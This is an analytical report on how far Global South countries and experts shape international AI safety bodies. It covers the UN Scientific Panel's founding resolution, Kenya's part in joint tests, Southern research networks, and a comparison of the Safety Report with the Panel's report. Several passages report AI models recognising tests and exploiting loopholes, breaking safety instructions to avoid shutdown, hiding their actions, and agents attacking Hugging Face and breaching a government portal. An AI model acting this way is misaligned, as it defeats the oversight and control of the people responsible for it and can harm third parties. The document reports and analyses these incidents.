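| Test | Safety Report | Network | Summits | UN Panel |
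|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | The chair | The members, with Britain coordinating | Mainly the host | The General Assembly sets the mandate, and the Panel's members choose the content |
| Who drafts? | 33 writers, one of them at an organisation outside Europe and North America | Mostly the leading institutes | The host and the negotiators | 40 members, at least 15 of whom work outside Europe and North America |
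| Who can block? | The chair | No published rule | A country can refuse to sign but can't stop the others | No government |
| Who pays? | Britain provides the secretariat | Apparently each member, for its own institute | The host runs the meeting; who pays for travel is unclear | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors |
| Has a Southern intervention changed the result? | Unknown, because the writers needn't answer comments | Yes, Kenya added test tasks | Yes, at least when India was host | Probably, in the resolution that created it |

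Countries' nominees can comment on the International AI Safety Report, but its writers can ignore their comments, which puts the nominees on the "consultation" rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The UN Panel gives its participants much more influence over drafting than over funding.

The summits show how much influence a host can have. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission said that India had persuaded leading developers in New Delhi to promise to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) calls these promises the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments. They are voluntary, and Singh had an interest in praising them, but they address a gap that Indian officials had complained about. A country that only attended the summit would have found it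 much harder to get these commitments.

The tests can also produce different results for a country's scientists and its government. Teresa Ludermir helps write the UN Panel's reports, but the Brazilian government can't tell her what to put in them.

### Counting members and signatures

Counts of who has joined or signed an initiative are much easier to find than evidence of influence. The best-known count is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body, and covers seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. The UN Panel later repeated the figure of 118 excluded countries, which probably came from this report.

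The choice of initiatives made part of this result inevitable. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so countries outside the G7 could not get a full score. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which had very broad support. The count is good evidence that small groups of countries did much of the early work, but it doesn't show that 118 countries had no part in AI governance.

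The Global Index for AI Safety 2025, which Zeng and colleagues cite, provides a second count. Only six of the 40 countries it covered had signed all five safety declarations it tracked. The index leaves out most of the world's countries, and the result depends heavily on which declarations it includes. For example, only ten countries signed the leaders' text in Seoul, and two of them, the United States and Britain, refused to sign the Paris text. If an index included both texts, at most eight countries could have a full set of signatures, even if others had wanted to sign.

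*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for each country's "depth of participation", including whether it belongs to a specialist AI body, has signed a joint statement, takes part in joint tests and has hosted a conference since 2024. Britain and Kenya would both meet the criterion on joint tests, although Britain led part of each of the Network's three exercises and Kenya led none.

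A signature is weak evidence of influence because a country can sign a text that others wrote. Officials had settled the security section of the New Delhi Declaration before the summit opened, and many of the 90 countries that signed the declaration may not have proposed any of its wording.

The lack of a signature is weak evidence of exclusion, too. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris because the statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. That refusal doesn't show that the United States lacks influence. China didn't sign in Seoul but did at the next summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI made safety commitments in Seoul even though its government didn't sign. Okolo and Raji report that five Latin American states took part in negotiating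 the Council of Europe's AI convention, but that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

### Who gained what in resolution 79/325?

The talks that created the UN Panel left a much better record, because the successive drafts are public. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, describes the main dispute in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating its experts. Northern countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, so others may remember the dispute differently.

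The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, a Group of 77 country, wrote the drafts. They didn't have full control over the text, though. In June, they told other delegations that they had based their second revision on governments' edits and their own "bridging proposals" (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

#### From the zero draft to the vote

The first full draft of the resolution to create the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, in March 2025, gave governments a limited role. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee all the Panel's work. The General Assembly would have elected another 40 people, but only to an advisory committee.

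Opinion outside the negotiations didn't divide neatly between North and South. ICC (2025), a business organisation, welcomed the small expert committee because it could keep up with the technology. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), from civil society groups, called for protection from both companies and states and for meaningful participation by Global Majority countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have created a stronger link to governments than the draft did, by having a council of 40 member states approve the experts.

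The first revision, on 15 May, came closest to giving developing countries the link they wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a new Plenary on AI under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A committee of 20 would choose the Panel's members. The Plenary would elect half of the committee from candidates nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

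The second revision, on 4 June, dropped the committee after less than three weeks (United Nations, 2025). Instead, the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to governments' nominations and then recommend a closed list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), which had welcomed the committee, called this revision "a clear regression". The third revision, published on 24 June, kept the governments' nominations and added a limit of two members per nationality.

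The fourth revision, on 17 July, dropped both provisions. Under the new text (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General had to take account of candidates from developing countries, but there was no mention of nominations by governments. The text also limited members by affiliation instead of nationality, so ten Americans from five universities could all have had seats.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put this text under a silence procedure, in which a draft goes forward unless a government objects before the deadline, which they set for 1 p.m. the next day. Togo had the same right to object as France, but a small delegation had about a day to notice what had changed and get instructions from home. Belonging to a bloc of 134 countries helps because one member with enough staff can warn the rest.

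The resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August restored both provisions and kept the limit by affiliation. Some government had presumably objected. The drafts don't show which one, but the final wording on nominations is closer to what Oweke says the Group of 77 wanted.

| Issue | The most that a draft offered | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Panel | A committee with half its members nominated by states | The Secretary-General proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints it |
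| Link to governments | A Plenary that gives the Panel input | The Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Result of the Global Dialogue | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Talks on "common understandings" |

Developing countries gained some say over who sits on the Panel, and Northern countries kept governments from influencing what it writes. This is closer to partnership than to tokenism on Arnstein's ladder, because the Group of 77 could refuse a text and bargain over the next one. The Group did less well on funding. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the starting point for the talks, had called for "active measures" to help developing countries take part in the Dialogue, but the adopted resolution relies on voluntary contributions to pay for travel.

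### What has Kenya done with its seat?

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the Network's launch that it would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

In the Network's multilingual exercise, Kenyan reviewers wrote the analysis of the Kiswahili answers. Vij and colleagues report that the reviewers found the models misunderstood some prompts and often mixed English into their answers. The participating institutes discussed which kinds of harm to test. But Adan and colleagues found that Singapore, which ran the tests, also wrote the guide for reviewers and built the tool for calculating results.

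Kenya had a larger role in the later exercise on AI agents. It was one of only two members outside the lead institutes to write new tasks, and it helped analyze the cybersecurity tests. In the Kenyan section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, some simulated users are openly malicious, while others mean well but ask for something risky. Without Kenya, the exercise might not have included fraud tasks written by people who know how such scams work in East Africa. Kenya's work changed an international test, and Kenyan staff are named as co-authors of both reports.

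Kenya still had little control over what happened to its tasks. Four institutes besides the leads contributed substantially to the design, and only Kenya's has no record of running models itself. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored the answers with its own tools. Adan and colleagues found no document giving Kenya the right to repeat the tests or reuse the tools afterwards. The European Union was in roughly the opposite position, since it ran tests that others had designed.

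Kenya may have chosen this role, but Thigo was clearly dissatisfied by February 2026, when he said in New Delhi that a safety network without the global majority was "not acceptable" and that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks to measure. He had reason to stress the Network's faults because he was speaking at the launch of a rival source of expertise, but his own government had a seat on the body he was criticising.

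More computing power would not be enough to change Kenya's position. Adan and colleagues describe a study led from Barcelona that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were co-authors for collecting images, not for design or analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware did not keep them out of the design and analysis.

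Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part, including its scoring. Kenya, for instance, could lead a part on mobile money fraud and keep the tools for its own use. Until Kenya has led a part like this, its seat gives it influence over the content of tests but little over their rules. No public evidence shows that a developer has fixed a model's fault in Kiswahili because of Kenya's work.

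### Can Southern researchers build their own bodies?

Researchers who start an organisation don't have to ask anyone for a place on its agenda. For example, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. They are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

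Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks civil society groups can find risks that laboratory tests miss because they are closer to the people who use AI. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells a chatbot that her waters have broken. Her words translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", so the chatbot may not send her to a clinic.

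The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including a study of effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools that give health workers information

These choices do well on the agenda-setting test because they mostly concern the deployment risks that Southern critics say others neglect. The work on procurement could have the most effect, because a health ministry with no power over a developer can still refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test.

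The network's funding is less clear. Digital Watch's summary of the launch lists no funder or budget. India's AI mission promised "all necessary support", and Microsoft committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data. Both could be useful, but the network may want to test Microsoft's products or criticise an Indian government system, and would then depend on the organisation it was scrutinising. No results from the five projects seem to be public yet.

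Thigo also suggested at the launch that the network publish a Global South AI safety report. Five months later, researchers presented early findings from such a report in Geneva, although they may have had the idea before he spoke.

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that several safety networks were starting at once, including ones in Africa and China. He wanted them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that no country can solve alone. This seems sensible because there are so few specialists, and the same people in Nairobi or Chennai may otherwise spend their time attending the networks' launch events.

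#### An African safety institute

The African AI Safety Institute is still a proposal. When Segun and colleagues argued for it in 2025, only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They also wrote that no country on the continent had a dedicated institute, although the Network's reports from the same year credit a "Kenya AISI". Even if Kenya has one, a regional institute could serve dozens of countries that have no institute of their own.

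No donor has publicly promised to pay for one. A plausible donor is the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries and employs one of the paper's authors.

Existing African projects give some idea of what such an institute would need. Adan and colleagues studied 12 evaluation projects involving African languages, data or institutions, and found that African researchers had a high degree of independence in only two. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation to study how much recorded speech a model needs to transcribe two African languages. The study needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. The South African team behind SAfriSenti tested how well models recognise sentiment in African languages with no outside funding, using its university's hardware, some rented computing power and volunteers.

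Other projects have been broader but depended more on companies. AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages with free computing credits from two providers, and the Uhura benchmark used OpenAI credits to test models including OpenAI's own. Researchers can publish critical results with such credits, but they may not be able to repeat the test on the next model if the company doesn't renew them.

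None of the 12 projects had secure funding beyond its current work, and none had access to a company's model before release. An African institute could solve the funding problem with a multi-year grant that the donor can't withdraw over an unwelcome finding. To test models before release, it would need an agreement with the developers. African governments could give it bargaining power by promising to ask for its test results before they buy a model.

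## Would wider expert participation change the conclusions or only their reception?

An expert panel's membership affects policy only indirectly. The members influence which questions the panel asks, and those questions limit what it can find. Someone then turns the findings into recommendations, and governments decide whether to act. Wider participation could make a difference at any of these steps, but that difference could still be lost at the next.

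Suppose a Kenyan fraud specialist joins a team writing a report. She asks whether models refuse to write mobile money scams in Kiswahili, a question her colleagues hadn't considered. The team finds a study in which the models often don't refuse, and the UN urges developers to fix the problem. Her question has changed the report, but the risk remains if no government can make the developers act. Alternatively, the team might have found the same study without her, and her participation might change only the report's reception, because Kenya's central bank takes it more seriously knowing she worked on it.

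The Safety Report's 2026 edition and the UN Panel's preliminary report offer the closest thing to a real comparison. Both review AI research, and they came out five months apart, but the UN Panel's members work in many more parts of the world than the Safety Report's writers do.

### What the two reports conclude

| Topic | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Has its own section | No reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |
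| Misuse | Sections on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks | Similar dangers, with poorer countries more exposed |
| Evaluation | Testing before release has become harder | The same, and evaluators should test whole systems in use |
| Languages | No section | Most languages are badly served |
| AI divide | No section, but notes uneven adoption | Has its own section |
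| Concentration of power | No section | Has its own section |

The two reports largely agree about severe risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models have become more likely to recognise a test and exploit its loopholes. The United Nations report says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that models in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. At the launch, the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

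Almost half of the Panel's members are citizens of China or Group of 77 countries, yet its warning about loss of control is as strong as anything in the Safety Report's summary. If experts from the Global South generally considered loss of control a Western obsession, the Panel would probably have played it down. However, the members endorsed the Panel's report only broadly, and some may disagree with the warning.

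On misuse, the reports differ more in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Panel agrees that AI is lowering the expertise such weapons require, but says science doesn't yet know how great the danger is. It adds that countries in the Global South are more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means to withstand an attack.

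The Panel advises evaluators to examine a system together with its tools, its users and the place where it is used. This is closer to what critics of the safety institutes have asked for.

The largest differences are in subjects that have no section in the Safety Report. The Panel says that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that AI serves only a small fraction of them well. Over 1,000 others already have the data and digital foundations that developers would need to serve them. The Panel also distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to influence it, and reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

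The Panel worries about concentration partly for economic reasons. A few dominant firms could charge everyone else high prices, and a government that relies on taxing wages could lose revenue if income moved from workers to the owners of AI. The Panel also fears that concentrated AI could help authoritarian governments and weaken democratic accountability.

So the more international body added subjects without contradicting the smaller team on the risks they both studied.

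### Why this is a weak experiment

The two groups are not independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and the German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the Panel.

The Panel also used the Safety Report as a source, which partly explains any agreement between the two reports. It cites the report for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma" of having to act before the evidence is in, and for the point that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. At least five of the Safety Report's writers (Rishi Bommasani, Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Elizabeth Seger) also co-wrote other works the Panel cites.

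Their scopes also differ, partly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed theirs to complement the Panel. Any difference in breadth therefore partly reflects this division of work, not just who participated.

Some differences come from timing. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it began using advanced models to look for them. The Panel could describe this in July, but the Safety Report could not, because it came out in February.

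The Safety Report's first edition covered the global divide, market concentration and bias, although almost all its writers worked in Europe and North America. This is the best reason to doubt that membership explains the broader scope. A geographically narrow team can cover these subjects if its chair wants it to, though a team with more members from poorer countries might have been slower to drop them.

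A fairer test would have two teams write the same chapter, such as one on AI and fraud, with the same instructions, deadline and access to research. One team could come mostly from London and San Francisco and the other from Nairobi, Delhi and São Paulo. Reviewers who didn't know which team wrote which draft could then compare them. This would cost little compared with a full report and would show whether the second team noticed anything the first had missed.

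### What individual members may have added

The Panel's references contain some clues about its members' influence. Its figures on the world's languages come from a paper that Panel member Anna Korhonen of Finland helped write, and it cites work on African languages led by another member, Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates. Neither is from sub-Saharan Africa, so what they had studied may have mattered more than where they came from.

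The Panel also devotes a section to how AI can erode a shared sense of reality, a subject close to Ressa's work as a journalist. But the Safety Report covers manipulation too, and the UN does not say which members wrote which parts.

More members also bring more employers with products to promote. One member, Andrei Neznamov, works for Sberbank, and the Panel's report names the bank's GigaChat model as one of Russia's contributions to open-weight AI, citing a post on the bank's blog. The passage is harmless, since it also lists models from Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere, but readers can't tell whether Neznamov had anything to do with it.

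The UN may have influenced the report more than any one member of the Panel did. The Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists, and says the Global Fund on AI that António Guterres proposed may help poorer countries. Both statements come close to recommendations, which the Panel's mandate is to avoid, as does its statement that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

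McNeil argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, even when a body's mandate is scientific. In his study of UN statements on AI since 2019, he found that the UN treats the global spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and he thinks the Panel shares this assumption. If so, the Panel's wide membership did little to change the framework it inherited. But many members from developing countries may agree with their governments that their countries need more AI. Early drafts would help settle this if they showed members questioning the assumption.

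AI companies don't seem to have gained influence through funding so far. The report acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The donors include no frontier developers, but also no governments or organisations from the Global South.

### When the research doesn't exist

A panel that only reviews research can't report findings nobody has produced. The Panel says evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. Economic studies focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not work where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

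Findings about AI's effect on work can differ sharply even between rich countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers. Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If American results don't hold in Denmark, there is little reason to expect them to hold in Lagos, where a trader may have no employer, contract or payslip.

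An economist from Lagos could make the report more honest by pointing this out to her colleagues on the Panel. But she still couldn't tell Nigeria's labour ministry how AI will affect market traders until someone paid for a study of them.

Participation can change the findings much more directly when researchers are running the tests. The Panel describes a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Systems translated smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes. A tester who couldn't read Tigrinya might have seen a fluent paragraph and passed it. Missing these errors would affect the findings themselves, because the patient would receive the wrong information whether or not anyone trusted the testers.

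In the Network's multilingual exercise, Kenyan reviewers found mistakes in much the same way when they corrected an automated grader. In both cases, people who knew the language made a difference before anyone wrote a report. By the time a draft reaches a government's nominee for comment, it is too late to collect new data, and the nominee can only ask the writers to admit what is missing.

### What the Panel chose to study next

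The Panel's first two briefs were not on child safety or the other subjects it had named in July.

The first, published on 21 September 2026, was about loss of control and examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the Panel's definition, a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long said this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Bengio said all three had come together that summer in a real system.

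The Panel said the immediate lesson of the incident was poor cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will remain controllable. It said a local failure could spread across borders, which may make AI safety a matter of collective security.

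The second brief, in November, was about capacity-building. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel described three routes for countries: using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building their own. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The Panel thought that data and its governance could be reused most widely but currently attract the least investment.

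According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN staff, the Panel again raises the problem of weaker safeguards in some languages. It suggests that countries develop test sets with native speakers so that they can check for themselves how a system performs.

The Panel may be too optimistic about narrow systems. According to Xinhua, it believes countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building systems for particular tasks or adapting open-weight models. A model that only identifies diseased cassava leaves is unlikely to deceive anyone, but using it wouldn't protect a country from other people's models. For example, an agent that OpenAI was still testing breached Australia's Medicare portal.

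The choice of subjects suggests that a panel with many members from developing countries can address both frontier risk and development, but the members' backgrounds may not have determined that choice. The first brief responded to an attack in the news, and the Panel released it as world leaders gathered in New York. The second came out just before the Bridgetown summit, and China and other governments had also asked for work on capacity.

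### Would people trust the same findings more?

Wider participation could matter even if every conclusion stayed the same. Officials who can't check a claim themselves may be more willing to rely on a report if someone from their own country helped write it.

*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. People's views of an organisation's legitimacy changed with what they were told about how it makes decisions and what those decisions achieve. Fewer of the qualities tested mattered for climate bodies, arguably the closer comparison for a scientific panel on AI, than for economic bodies.

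These results concern the public's view of organisations that make policy, so they may not apply to ministry officials deciding whether to use a scientific panel's report. Researchers could test this more directly for AI by giving officials in Kenya and Pakistan the same finding about a model and randomly varying the team they say produced it. If officials believed the finding more when the team included people from their region, the difference would be due entirely to reception. No such experiment on AI seems to have been published.

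The topics a report covers also affect how people receive it. The Panel's July report covered several, so journalists could emphasize different ones. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* led with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* also covered the risks, but it had a separate section on the gap in computing power and related that gap to India's own investments. An Indian official who cared little about loss of control would still have had a reason to keep reading. This benefit comes from the Panel's broader scope, which a narrow team could also have chosen.

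Governments and their media can also pick out the findings that suit them. Xinhua, China's state news agency, used its headline to report the Panel's point that countries don't need frontier models. The Panel did say this, but the message is also convenient for a country whose companies offer open-weight models to the Global South.

### Have governments acted on the findings?

It is hard to find a law or government decision that clearly resulted from either report, though praise is easier to find. The British minister Kanishka Narayan called the Safety Report "an essential tool for policymakers" in a foreword to it, but his government pays for the report's secretariat.

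The UN Panel's first brief came out on the same day that governments led by Finland and Norway adopted their statement on AI oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Diplomats usually agree on such a text beforehand, so the brief is unlikely to have caused the statement, but it may have helped win support for it later. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by the time of the Bridgetown summit.

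Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave a different explanation for governments' interest. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he said the Bridgetown summit came from concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked websites and acted against their users' goals. He said 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat and had every reason to credit its work, which makes his emphasis on the incidents telling.

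The Panel's broader view of risk resembled what the UN then asked governments to discuss. Gill told Goldberg that risks "do not arise only at the frontier", but wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. One of the summit's two round tables was about managing risks, and the other covered access, inclusion and languages. But Gill's office supports the Panel and helped to prepare the summit, so the Panel could have influenced the summit's agenda, or the reverse.

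Even a government that accepts every finding may be unable to act. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill reported by Head Topics. A warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks is of limited use to a ministry that has no such team to call.

Market power also matters. Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The EU could credibly threaten to exclude companies that refused, but Barbados would need many other countries to join it, however much its experts had contributed to the reports.

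### The case for small expert bodies

A small team can usually work faster, share secrets more safely and take positions that a larger group would argue over. These advantages justify using a small team for some jobs more than for others.

The UN Panel shows that 40 people from 37 countries can write quickly, at least with help from a secretariat. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its first brief came out about two months after the July attack on Hugging Face. The secretariat included three drafting staff from the United Nations University.

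The speed somewhat reduced the report's quality. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. But according to a later section, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940, so the summary changed the date and left out the country. The mistake doesn't affect the Panel's main conclusions, but outside reviewers like the Safety Report's might well have caught it. Adding reviewers would do more to prevent such mistakes than reducing the number of members.

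Agreement is harder in a large group, so the Panel's reliance on consensus could delay an early warning that only a few specialists understand. Suppose two laboratories found that a new model could hide its abilities from every existing test. Bengio could include their result in the Safety Report with a note on its uncertainty, even if most of his advisers wanted to wait. On the Panel, he would have to persuade his colleagues first. But a chair with the authority Bengio has over the Safety Report can also leave out subjects that matter to other people.

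The case for small bodies is strongest when information is confidential. If a model found an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use, its developer could reasonably share the details with a few vetted testers. It would be reckless to send them to 40 people, some of whom work for rival developers or a Russian state bank.

But neither report needs such details, because both summarise existing research. Confidentiality is a reason to keep testing teams, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, small, but it has little bearing on who should interpret the results. Even small teams don't automatically get access. The Panel notes that one promising way to detect dishonesty requires data from inside a model, and that independent testers can use this method on closed models only if developers give them access.

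Small size also has little to do with keeping governments from editing the text, since the UN Panel has that freedom with 40 members.
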